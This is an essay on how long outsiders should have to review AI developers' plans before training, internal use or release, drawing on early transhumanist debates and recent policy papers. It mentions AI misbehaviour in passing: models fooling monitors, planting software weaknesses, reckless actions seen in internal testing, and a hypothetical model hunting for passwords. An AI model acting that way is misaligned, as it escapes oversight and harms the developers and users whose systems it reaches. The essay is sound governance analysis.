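# Disclosure Periods Before Risky AI Projects: How Long Outsiders Should Have to Review the Plans

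## What is disclosed, to whom, and when the clock starts

A disclosure period is the time between the day an AI developer tells outsiders about a planned step and the day it takes that step. The step might be a large training run for a new model, the model's first use by the company's staff, or its sale to the public. The outsiders might be a government office, a team of hired testers, or the general public. The idea goes back to transhumanists around 2000, who wanted to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits and worried that a machine smarter than its makers might arrive with little warning. It returned in the 2020s, once a few companies were training very large models and governments were learning about them from the companies' announcements.

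Most rules now in force apply late in the process. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice with laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Congress. They found that obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outside users.

### The stages of a project

A project starts with a design, in which engineers decide what data to use, how much computation to use and what they expect the model to be able to do. The training run, which is the computation that produces the model, comes next. Companies plan this run long in advance for the largest models, and Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that a company already knows when, where and how it will conduct the run before it begins.

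Testing follows, often alongside further training. Staff, sometimes with outside help, measure the model's abilities and try to provoke bad behaviour. The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own organisation uses the trained model before any release. Employees may have it write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor. Release is the last stage. A company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, so that it can still change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and then nobody can undo the release. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

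The boundaries between these stages are blurry. Kwon and Casper note that companies can adjust internal systems continuously, because no customers depend on a stable version, so there may be no obvious day on which a model enters service. Definitions of internal deployment also differ. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that carries out AI research, generates training data or maintains the company's core systems as internally deployed, even if customers can use it as well. That definition suits continuing oversight, but the narrower one, use before release, works better for a disclosure period because the period needs a date.

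A disclosure period might end before the developer commits to a design, starts the training run, lets a test version reach the internet, begins to rely on the model internally, or releases it to customers. A later end point gives reviewers more to examine but leaves them fewer decisions to influence.

### Five choices

A disclosure rule specifies what the developer discloses, who sees it, which event starts the clock, how long the clock runs, and the default at expiry, meaning what happens if the period ends and the reviewers have said nothing. Two rules that both set a thirty-day period can differ in almost every other respect.

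Before training, a company can disclose only its plans. Belfield's list includes the expected start and end of the run, the amount of computation, a description of the data (including, for instance, whether it contains biological sequences), the model's expected capability, the location and security of the computers, and the names of the testers and how many weeks they will have. Reviewers can check these items against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it, so a reviewer would have reason to question a company that forecasts a modest model from an enormous run.

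After training, the developer can also disclose facts about a real system. Charnock and colleagues want to know which tasks the model performs inside the company, whether it works for seconds or days without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors.

In plan review, outsiders examine a design, training plan or safety plan before the system exists. They read, calculate and argue, and may catch a bad choice of data while it is still easy to reverse. In model review, outsiders run experiments on a trained model before its release, and may find behaviour that nobody forecast. Belfield concedes that training produces surprises even when everyone has done their best to predict the result, so a good plan review cannot replace tests of the model.

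What is disclosed, and when, can depend on the audience. Belfield would have a company state publicly that its security is adequate and give the details only to trusted bodies such as its home government. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could immediately tell auditors and regulators which family of models an internal system belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. The public may then have less time to review a project than regulators do, perhaps ten days instead of thirty.

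The event that starts the clock can also be unclear. The laws use words such as "deploy", and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal use, found that in most cases the word could cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper interpret the European act as probably covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use. California and New York address internal use explicitly but don't define key trigger words such as "extensively". A developer and a regulator could disagree by months about when a clock tied to such words should have started.

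The length of a disclosure period in calendar days can overstate the time reviewers have to work. If testers receive a model on day twenty of a thirty-day period, they have ten days to review it. The voluntary American scheme in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for access for "up to 30 days", which sets a maximum but no minimum.

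### Notice, waiting and their neighbours

Notice is a statement to outsiders that the developer plans a step. Notice alone doesn't require anyone to wait, so a company could announce a training run on Monday and begin it on Tuesday. A waiting period is a time during which the developer may not take the step. Proposals usually include both, but either can exist alone, and a company may accept one and oppose the other.

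A disclosure period differs from a general pause because it applies to a single project and lets other work continue. A general pause stops a whole class of work, at one company or at all of them, whether or not anyone has disclosed a plan.

Reports issued on or after release day also fall outside the definition. Developers commonly publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, when they launch the model. It may be detailed and candid, but readers learn of the release only as it happens. California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use can also come too late, because they go to the regulator on a fixed schedule and a model could be in use for weeks before the next one is due.

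### Why early writers looked to the moment of building

The early transhumanists cared most about the moment when someone would switch the machine on, because the machine they had in mind was a seed AI. LessWrong, a discussion site, defines a seed AI on its *Seed AI* page as one that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help and might climb from minimal intelligence to beyond the human level. The site credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in the United States. He was working toward Friendly AI, an advanced AI designed to be reliably benevolent. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, describes it as an AI whose actions are on the whole good for humans.

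In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) told designers to prepare for an AI to climb to superintelligence in "weeks or hours", and to assume that the first version had to get there without a single irrecoverable mistake. He meant this partly as a safety margin, but he also thought an extremely fast climb was the most likely outcome. He believed a hostile superhuman AI would probably mean total loss for humanity even if it were kept in a basement with no internet connection and a single text terminal.

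If all that is true, building the system and releasing it are the same event, and a thirty-day review of the finished system would start after the danger had begun. If the climb took hours, it would be over with most of the review period remaining.

Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, an earlier program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had taken a real though tiny risk in switching it on, and that the only safeguard was that runaway improvement happened to be impossible. As far as he knew, nobody had regarded the program as a risk. He proposed that later systems monitor their own rate of improvement. If a program that normally made 1,000 improvements a day made 50,000 within 24 hours, it would alert its programmers and stop improving itself, and it would shut down if 1,000 more went through anyway. He wanted the count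 checked after every improvement, since a fast machine might improve a great deal in an hour. An outside committee could not respond that quickly, so it would have to contribute before the program ran.

The argument depends on the speed of development. Developers today build frontier models in long training runs, with people making decisions along the way, and a finished model does nothing until someone runs it. This leaves time for a review between building a model and releasing it.

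### Models that act before release

But developers do run their models in the gap, which weakens that reassurance. They give the models tools during training and testing, and more tools once staff start to use them. According to Kwon and Casper, internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and may have permission to change experimental code or start new training runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty or compromised model in such a position could plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data of its successors. A model doesn't have to be a seed AI to do this. It only has to be capable and have access to something that matters, and the harm could spread outside the company if the model can reach computers there.

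METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. This is right about prevention but too strong about detection, because a developer can keep records and hand them over. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, for example, reported reckless actions that the developer, Anthropic, had seen in testing and early internal use. Readers could learn from the account, but they could no longer influence the conditions under which the model had acted.

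Anthropic moved one check earlier. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before its wider internal use as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. This created a waiting period before internal use, but not a disclosure period, because the company conducted the review itself. Staff got access to an early version on February 24, 2026, and the public risk report from Anthropic (2026) is dated April 7, six weeks later.

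### One project under three rules

In this invented example, a developer called Larch has written its design and training plan by 1 March 2027. Training runs from 1 September to 30 November. Testing starts on 1 December, staff begin to use the model on 10 January 2028, and customers get it on 3 April. Suppose Larch can keep to these dates under any of the rules below.

| Rule | Clock runs | What a reviewer can examine | What Larch can still change |
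|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before release | 4 March to 3 April 2028 | The finished model, its safeguards, records of testing and internal use | Filters, further training, who gets access, the release itself |
| 30 days before internal use | 11 December 2027 to 10 January 2028 | The trained model, early test results, the list of systems it will reach | Permissions, monitoring, the tasks it receives, whether staff use it at all |
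| Six months before training | 1 March to 1 September 2027 | The design, data, planned computation, forecast of abilities, safety plan | Data, size of the run, stopping points, security, choice of testers, whether the run happens |

Now give the model a bad habit. When it cannot finish a task, it hunts for passwords to other machines.

Under the release rule, a competent tester has a fair chance of finding this in March. Larch can then retrain the model, restrict it or hold it back. If Larch had planned an open-weight release, this is its last chance to hold the model back effectively. But staff have already been using the model for 54 days when the clock starts. If the model found any passwords in January, the review comes too late to protect them.

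Under the internal-use rule, the same tester might find the habit before the model gets access to Larch's main systems, and could ask for tighter permissions or human approval of certain actions. But the training run and the first ten days of testing would already be over, so the tester could not prevent anything the model did during them. It is also unclear what Larch's own engineers may do with the model during the thirty days, because extended testing can look much like use.

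Under the training rule, reviewers can't find the habit because the model doesn't exist yet. But they can notice that the plan gives the model an internet connection during training, and that Larch has named no result that would make it stop the run. Larch can easily fix both problems in April 2027. It can also easily remove a worrying dataset then, but after November it would have to train the model again to fully remove the dataset's effects.

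Plans are more likely to change during the long period than during the short ones. If Larch doubles the computation in July and the clock keeps running, the reviewers will have spent four months on a different project. But if every change restarts the clock, Larch may never begin. A workable rule would have to specify how large a change must be to restart the clock, and current law offers little to copy. Kwon and Casper found that neither California nor New York defines which changes to a system require a new disclosure between scheduled reports.

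The reviewers may not have responded by 1 September, perhaps because they are satisfied, or perhaps because two of them left in June and nobody has opened the file. Larch starts training that morning if the default is to proceed, but if the project stays blocked by default, Larch has to wait without knowing whether anything is wrong with its plan.

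## The first arguments among transhumanists about review before building

Around 2000, transhumanists argued about most of these choices on two mailing lists, usually without separating one choice from another. The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation in the United States. SL4 was a smaller list specifically for discussing superhuman AI. Many of the posts concerned the Singularity Institute, which started in July 2000. It intended to design, build and teach the first seed AI itself, according to an announcement on the website of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted nanotechnology and warned of its dangers.

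### An open project with a quiet ending

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that his *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) was open to the public. He defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He aimed for 2010 and would have preferred 2005, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, which he thought was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity.

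He proposed to publish the source code of the AI's core architecture and let anyone work on it, as programmers did with Linux. He argued that a closed team would use up its money writing and debugging its own tools, while volunteers would do much of that work for free and some would think of better designs. Outsiders could also have used the code to check the design for dangers, but he didn't base his argument on that.

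With an open project, outsiders would have had years to read the architecture, but no warning of when the finished system would start. Yudkowsky expected to run what he called the Last Program on rented supercomputers. He hoped the suppliers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye", and that, with luck, it would succeed quickly and quietly.

He opposed compulsory disclosure. He listed "regulations requiring public disclosure" among the measures that fear of technology might produce, and told supporters to be ready to fight or evade rules on AI development. He also told them to keep copies of their work offshore and to remember that the project might have to move to Australia or China. If a government banned AI research completely, he said, contributors could submit code anonymously.

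In a note on the copy dated 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute no longer planned to develop the seed AI openly, and that a private research team would design it in three stages. He kept the open plan as a fallback, but now thought that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed. Since he had valued openness mainly for the free labour, this removed most of his reason for it. As a side effect, outsiders would lose their early look at the design.

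### Police and contingency plans

By the autumn of 2000 the Extropians were arguing about whether anyone should be able to stop such a team. Eugene Leitl, who worked on molecular circuitry, wanted a temporary halt to dangerous research. Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 29 September, in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, that he wasn't enthusiastic about trusting the competence of whoever built the first AI, but that coercion would make matters worse. He wrote that all he could do was publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

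Brian Atkins, a director of the Institute, told Leitl that there were no "Turing Police", the agency that hunts illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and that he saw none developing. "Perhaps there should be one," Leitl replied, but he didn't intend to campaign for it because he thought himself bad at politics and didn't expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades. He asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reassess whether they would end up with the system they meant to build, especially if they used evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by variation and selection. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, answered on 2 October that the Institute had no plans to use such algorithms. The exchange was a small plan review in which an outsider asked about one design choice and got an answer before anyone had built anything.

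Atkins also forwarded an SL4 post by Ben Goertzel, whose company was developing an AI system called Webmind. Goertzel worried that one selfish Webmind could exploit a community of compassionate ones. He considered a global authority that would allow only compassionate systems onto the internet, an idea he called "benevolent fascism". He rejected it because nobody owned the internet, so nobody could enforce the rule. He proposed instead that the other Webminds refuse to deal with selfish ones, which would work only after release and only if they could recognise selfishness.

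James Rogers made a more practical proposal in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000). He complained that most plans for AI had deployment schemes so poor that they were "grossly negligent", and he wanted developers to prepare as an army would, with many contingency plans. If the plans weren't ready when the AI was, developers should restrict its computing resources until they were. Rogers thought a restricted AI would still be extremely useful, and could help pay for moving people off the planet before anyone removed the limits.

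This would have put the wait after construction, which made sense only if the resource limits would hold. Rogers argued that an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else, but Yudkowsky did not trust confinement. In another reply headed *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Atkins (2000) wrote that nobody was likely to police all the AIs that hackers and scientists would produce over the next twenty years at most. He also denied that the Institute planned a careless deployment, but did not address resource limits.

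### Spike Jones asks about the off switch

A month later a sympathetic reader, Spike Jones, asked the Institute about its safeguards. He had noticed that nanotechnology's advocates always mentioned safety measures when they spoke in public. One such measure was Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which tiny machines depend on instructions sent from outside and stop when the signal stops. Jones asked what the Institute's equivalent was and whether it would have an off switch.

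Atkins (2000), in *Re: Humor: helping Eliezer to fulfill his full potential*, replied on 6 November that he thought about safety every day. He said that the work was still conceptual, that a paper on safety at the same level would follow fairly soon, and that an off switch was "not currently in the plans". The Institute meant to reduce every possible risk before turning the system on, and Atkins believed it could because it controlled the starting conditions and could run simulations. His answer left all the checking to the builder, whose simulations could contain the same mistaken assumptions as the design.

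Atkins added that the Institute had come across a rival project, due by about 2003, with a greater than zero chance of "waking up". He wished AI had an equivalent of the Foresight Institute. Foresight had no power to approve or forbid anything, and he had just remarked that it couldn't control how nanotechnology turned out, so he presumably wanted a body that would study and publicise the risks. He didn't say whether the rival would have to show its plans to such a body.

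Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, answered two hours later. He had already put "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?" on the list of topics for a retreat planned for February or March 2001, probably in Las Vegas (More, 2000, *AI safeguards*). He wanted participants to discuss whether safeguards were feasible and how AI might develop, for example through a sudden runaway or a gradual merging of people and machines. The proposed retreat was for debate and had no role in approving projects.

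### Fifty-eight days of comment

On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced an "open commentary" draft of what became *Creating Friendly AI*, inviting academics and futurists to comment before the official launch. He asked readers to check a list of frequent questions before commenting, in case he had already dealt with their points. A notice to Foresight's readers, *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, gave mid-June as the tentative launch date and invited discussion at a Foresight meeting that weekend. Version 1.0 came out on 15 June, 58 days after the draft.

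The draft therefore had a real comment period, with an approximate end announced at the start. But it was due to end with the launch of a document, and no AI project was on hold for the comments. The version history in Yudkowsky's final text records what changed in the meantime.

| Date in 2001 | Version | Size | Recorded changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April | 0.9 | 748K | Draft opens for comment |
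| 24 April | 0.9.01 | Not given | Printable copy, "minor suggested bugfixes" |
| 18 May | 0.9.02 | 782K | Original document split in two, minor fixes |
| 7 June | 0.9.03 | 822K | Parts renamed and separated, numerous fixes; not uploaded |
| 10 June | 0.9.04 | 860K | One new section, others moved, more fixes; not uploaded |
| 12 June | 0.9.05 | 909K | New material in three sections |
| 15 June | 1.0 | 909K | Official release |

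The history contains no sign that a comment changed the design. Only the entry for 24 April credits anyone's suggestions, and it describes them as minor. Readers may have prompted some of the later fixes, or influenced Yudkowsky in ways he didn't record.

Readers also had much less than 58 days to review part of the text. The full text grew by 127K after 18 May, about a seventh of its final length, and Yudkowsky did not upload the first two versions that contained new material from June. The earliest the public could have seen all the additions was 12 June, three days before the launch.

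Leitl raised a more basic objection during the comment period. He thought any non-negligible chance of catastrophe was reason enough to wait, and asked developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001) replied on 30 April, in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, that this attitude could increase the danger. Suppose that accepting AI development meant a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while restraint had a 1 percent chance of removing the risk entirely and a 99 percent chance of raising it to 60 percent, because secret groups would do the work instead. Someone who refused to accept any risk would choose restraint, even though its overall risk would be 59.4 percent.

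The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky chose the percentages to illustrate a mistake rather than estimating them from evidence. The example also fits a ban better than a short wait, which would give secret groups less time to overtake an open project. But Leitl had not said how long he wanted developers to hold back, or how they would know they were ready. Yudkowsky told him to explain why slowing down would reduce risk, and to do so in as much detail as Yudkowsky had used to explain the opposite.

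### Publication as a builder's need

The Institute was getting publicity at the time. *Making HAL Your Pal*, a news article that someone forwarded to the Extropians list, reported that Yudkowsky had once put the chance of the Singularity at 5 percent when a researcher started up a program that the researcher hoped would be AI-like. Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems, thought Yudkowsky should use the attention to get his own system built.

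In a message quoted on 19 April by Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal*, Tymes argued that publishing everything was necessary in practice to finish the project, because one person working alone on something so complex would take almost forever. Writing notes that a stranger could build from would also force Yudkowsky to organise his ideas, which could seem complete in his head when they weren't. Even partial notes would help, because everyone could see the gaps.

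Tymes gave an example from his own work. He had once posted a plasma engine calculator to the list and noticed errors in it only afterwards. As far as he knew, no other reader had found them. His example is better evidence that publishing helps authors find their own mistakes than that outside reviewers will find them.

Tymes wanted Yudkowsky to send all the details to interested people quickly, "not delayed for weeks". He thought this might bring a Singularity with Friendly AI between 2005 and 2010, instead of one with unfriendly AI in 2030 or later, though he put the chance of making that difference in single digits at best. He opposed a delay before disclosure, and did not ask Yudkowsky to wait after disclosing anything.

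Yudkowsky answered a related complaint from Tymes the same day in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). He wrote that the Institute had one full-time worker, who had other priorities and would burn out if he tried to get everything to everyone. He had made an exception for Goertzel, who wanted to know how to build a Friendly version of Webmind. He dropped everything else and wrote a paper with diagrams in about a week, and then the Webmind project collapsed. His account suggests that even a willing builder may have to stop building to explain a plan.

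Builders were also the most active reviewers of one another's designs. Before the Friendly AI draft appeared, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that he and Goertzel had traded comments on SL4 and were postponing a fuller discussion until each could read the other's new documents. In *New Novamente team members sought* (February 2002), Goertzel described his next project, Novamente, as a seed AI that could start a very rapid rise in intelligence once complete. He had not published the 300-page manuscript containing its design.

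Yudkowsky asked about the system's goals, and on 8 March Goertzel posted a rough draft of a few paragraphs on safety. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) doubted that friendliness would survive repeated self-modification. If the AI made a small error about what counted as friendly, it would use the mistaken idea to guide its next change, and the errors might accumulate. He suggested that constant contact with friendly people might keep its values close to theirs. This short, voluntary disclosure revealed a serious uncertainty in the plan while the builders could still work on it. Goertzel set no deadline for responses and did not promise to pause work while waiting for them.

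### Hibbard's three choices

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin in Madison called for a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He looked mainly to the state at the time, though in 2008 he wrote a paper called *Open Source AI*. He expected rich companies and governments to own the most powerful systems and give them values that served their owners. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and had relied on the ability of the best researchers. Hibbard thought it was dangerous to trust those researchers' good intentions.

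Yudkowsky replied the next day that the greater danger was someone destroying the world by accident. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he denied that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. He knew of no guidelines that would protect a project unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them on their own. He was willing to treat the matter as ordinary politics if Hibbard meant systems that could not improve themselves rapidly.

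Hibbard's own critique is evidence against the strongest reading of this, because he was an outsider who found real gaps by reading a plan, even if he could not have certified a complete one as safe. He pointed out that the Institute's guidelines did not rigorously define crucial words such as "valid" and "good", and that nobody had specified which values would guide the AI while it was still learning. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete.

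The critique came almost 23 months after version 1.0. Yudkowsky had meanwhile become more worried himself. According to a reader's comment on his later essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he realised in late 2002 that building a Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. The delay doesn't mean that a reviewer needs two years, since Hibbard might have found the same gaps in a week if he had examined the draft in April 2001. But nobody closed them during the 58 days.

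Goertzel traced much of the disagreement to how fast people expected AI to develop. He wrote that government regulation and careful peer review might be relevant if AI developed gradually, but would matter less if one clever design suddenly improved itself. He expected something in between. Hibbard (2003) took up this point on 26 May in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* and set out three choices for public policy.

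- *Prohibit AI*, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had advocated in 2000. Hibbard considered this technically impossible, because people could build outlaw AIs, and politically unlikely, because the public would want the benefits.
- *Allow AI without regulation*, which he took to be the view of the Institute and most SL4 members. He expected frightened voters to make this politically impossible as soon as machines showed real intelligence. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, though he gave no calculation.
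- *Allow AI and regulate it*, which he called the best of several bad alternatives.

Hibbard then answered critics who claimed that regulators could not understand the designs. He replied that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, as with other dangerous technologies, and that governments had employed very able people on the Manhattan Project. Others feared that rules would slow honest projects and let a reckless one win. Hibbard thought a reckless project would be hindered more, because it would have to hide its large computers, staff and network use, while governments could spend enormous sums on safe AI. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem" and could only hope for more cooperation by the time it mattered.

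His answer about speed was weaker. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because even a very intelligent machine would need long experience to develop good judgement. He acknowledged that if he was wrong, his regulators might act too late. He thought regulation would be counterproductive in 2003, when nobody was close to real intelligence, and that political pressure for it would come only after a breakthrough.

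### Who would come forward

A regulator can review only the plans it knows about. In *Re: Is this safe/prudent?* (August 2003), Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, considered which builders would reveal themselves. He built eight scenarios from three yes-or-no questions: whether an AI could rapidly develop itself, whether the first version would be hard to build, and whether people expected large effects.

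If a seed AI was possible and easy to build, a small group might succeed in a cellar. Members who thought this too dangerous could warn the public, but that would lead to police raids on AI developers. Members who trusted themselves to do it safely would do better to work in secret and hope to be first. If a seed AI was hard to build, only large projects mattered, and believers would go public only if they had a good chance of joining or competing with one. People who expected AI to be harmless or almost certainly good had reason to publish the code, since they wanted AI sooner. Sandberg concluded that believers in seed AI would mostly keep quiet unless they had good connections in Washington.

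A voluntary rule would miss the builders who were both confident and secretive. Yudkowsky and Goertzel only partly fit the prediction, because both believed in seed AI and discussed it publicly. But Yudkowsky had not published the detailed specifications that Tymes wanted, and Goertzel had shared only a few paragraphs about a 300-page design.

### No stated length

These posts debated whether to disclose a plan and to whom, but none proposed a specific length for the review. When the writers mentioned years or decades, they were predicting when dangerous AI would arrive. The archives are large, and other posts may propose a length, as may the draft regulation that Hibbard wrote at the Institute's request.

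Their disagreement about speed may explain why nobody proposed a specific length for the review period. People who expected a sudden climb doubted that outsiders could judge the design, while Hibbard thought they could but believed the need was decades away. He and Rogers both wanted builders to wait until a condition was met, rather than for a set period. Rogers would have let builders lift the limits once their contingency plans were ready, and Hibbard would have required them to satisfy a regulator, however long that took.

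## Publishing the plan to everyone or showing it to a chosen few

A developer that wants criticism before it builds can publish its plan or show it in confidence to people it trusts. The choice affects how long the review can last, because anyone who reads the plan may be able to copy it.

### The case for publishing

One of the main arguments for openness came out of military research. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who advised the Foresight Institute, argued that a democracy in a long peacetime rivalry gains more from openness than its adversaries do. He accepted that publication gives adversaries useful information, but thought the gain at home was larger because open projects correct their mistakes faster. His colleagues at the institute wrote in an obituary, *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor*, that the essay still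 guided their work.

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige, politics or money. Removing a cherished error takes a fight. In open science the fight takes place in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project it nearly always becomes political, and the stronger faction wins. Kantrowitz expected openness to matter most when a project attempts a large advance, since planners can't foresee most of the problems, and a first superhuman AI fits that description very well.

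Kantrowitz's best example came from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes. The agency feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to its secrets would reveal weaknesses in other countries' codes, and that those countries would then fix them. Kantrowitz pointed out that if other governments' experts, working in secret, could miss flaws that a few outsiders would find, America's could too.

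Wei Dai made a related argument in 2011, in a LessWrong discussion with members of the Singularity Institute. Dai, who had himself published an attack on a security protocol, said he feared that a team would prove an AI design safe and then discover that either the proof or its definition of safety was wrong. Both mistakes happen often in cryptography, where researchers have kept finding them after decades of work on how to write the proofs.

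Another participant asked why proofs that an algorithm works seem to fail less often than security proofs. Dai suggested that people can test an algorithm, so they seldom try to prove a false claim about one, and that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". He thought proofs of friendliness would be worse than security proofs on both counts. If he was right, a small expert panel's approval is weak evidence of safety, and a design needs long review by people trying to break it.

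Dai wanted the Institute to publish its strategic reasoning, so that outsiders could point out errors and donors could judge it. He did not conclude that developers should publish their designs, and in the same discussion he listed leaks of AI advances among the ways a Friendly AI project could do harm.

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued for open designs, partly for reasons of public consent. He held that people who design and finance superhuman AI act as agents for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. Because agents who work unseen are tempted to serve themselves, he wanted the law to recognise this relationship and require transparency. His argument holds even if public readers find no errors, because the people affected can examine the decision and consult experts they trust, which they can't do if only a secret panel sees the plan.

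He also thought it impossible to prove that an AI would stay friendly, since the proof would have to cover what the AI could achieve in the physical world. He considered the next best safeguard to be having as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. He drew on his experience with Vis5D, a three-dimensional graphics program he released as open source in 1989. He had expected trouble but found the users generous and helpful. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. A malicious user could also do much less harm with a graphics program than with an advanced AI.

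Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, took the same side more cautiously. Goertzel had kept the Novamente manuscript to himself ten years earlier, but now worked on OpenCog, an open-source project. He and Joel Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites, "even if they are genuine saints", and said that closed software projects rarely get as much criticism as public code. They took seriously the risk that terrorists could copy the code, but observed that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on the internet, apparently because their members seldom had the skills to build working systems from it. They conceded that nobody could measure how much protection this lack of skill provides. Part of the engineering is already done in published code, so the protection may be weaker for software than for textbooks.

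The most radical proposal came in 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a group known for the AI 2027 scenario. It recommended that the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI under "total research transparency", which roughly means that everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The models' trained parameters and customer data would stay protected.

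Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author works at METR, supported the idea with experience from METR's review of four companies. The reviewers had to write their questions in advance and tie each one clearly to the risk of a misaligned model. They couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff then went over the answers. The author quoted a friend who compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. With full access, reviewers could follow up on things they hadn't known to ask about.

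### The case for a chosen few

By early 2013 the Singularity Institute was deciding case by case what to publish. One of its leaders told LessWrong readers that he was about to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to decide whether to release one piece of research. The Institute planned to discuss low-risk questions in public and share safety ideas with other AI developers, but hold back results that might help someone build a dangerous system. It didn't expect its own design to be ahead of everyone else's, so it had reason to fear that a faster team would use what it published.

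*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post written after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, contrasts Yudkowsky's policy with Goertzel's. Yudkowsky wanted to keep ideas about implementation away from unsafe teams altogether, while Goertzel was willing to let secretive and unsafe teams have his ideas if openness sped up the teams that exposed their work to criticism.

Expert readers also need less explanation. In the 2011 discussion with Dai, someone from the Institute said he expected to learn more from an hour each with two well-informed researchers than from four hours of writing for casual readers. He thought few strangers knew enough to give useful strategic advice. Dai replied that public discussion can create experts. LessWrong's debates on decision theory had produced progress and a pool of interested people, some of whom became the Institute's research associates.

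A later LessWrong comment linked secrecy to the length of review. The commenter suggested that a team that believes it has invented Friendly AI should share the design with many trustworthy people before turning it on, but otherwise keep it as secret as possible so that the reviewers can take their time. If the team published the design instead, every capable rival could start building from it that day, and the reviewers would have to finish before the fastest rival finished building.

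To illustrate how much difference this could make, suppose Larch, the developer in the earlier example, has a design it could build in three months. A rival would need nine months to copy the design after reading it, but 24 months to develop an equivalent without reading it.

| | Public review | Secret review |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a rival finishes | 9 months | 24 months |
| Time Larch needs to build | 3 months | 3 months |
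| Longest review that keeps Larch first | 6 months | 21 months |
| Same, if Larch also needs 6 months for safety work after building | None | 15 months |

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers a hypothetical in which a control mechanism takes six months to design and test, and engineers can only start once the rest of the AI is working. If several teams are close behind, a leading team that stops to do this work loses its lead to a less careful one. With enough competitors, Bostrom expected at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

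The advantage of secrecy in this example depends on the rival. If the rival would do the same review and safety work, Larch loses only its lead and the public loses nothing. The advantage also shrinks if rivals can't use the plan. A plan for a frontier training run is useful mainly to the few organisations with enough computers to carry it out, though these are also the rivals most likely to finish first.

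### How each side answers the other

For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information behind its report. During an exercise, one employee worked alone for three weeks and couldn't give his manager any hint of how it was going. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, new considerations came up almost immediately. Twenty-one months of secret review may therefore produce much less useful thinking than 21 months of open discussion, because a reviewer who gets stuck can't ask the person who would know the answer.

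Secrecy may also be hard to keep for that long. The LessWrong commenter thought the review would be harder to hide than the design, because people notice when top physicists keep disappearing. Any reviewer could also leak the plan. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in a year, the risk of a leak that year would be about 10 percent with five reviewers and about 33 percent with twenty. The developer would therefore have to trade the number of reviewers against the time they get.

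Kantrowitz's essay also implies that a secret review would work best in its first months. He agreed that secrecy can work well for a short time in a new organisation, such as the scientific bodies that governments set up at the start of the Second World War, because recruits bring honest habits from open science. Later, people learn to use secrecy to hide failures and advance their careers, and the habit spreads.

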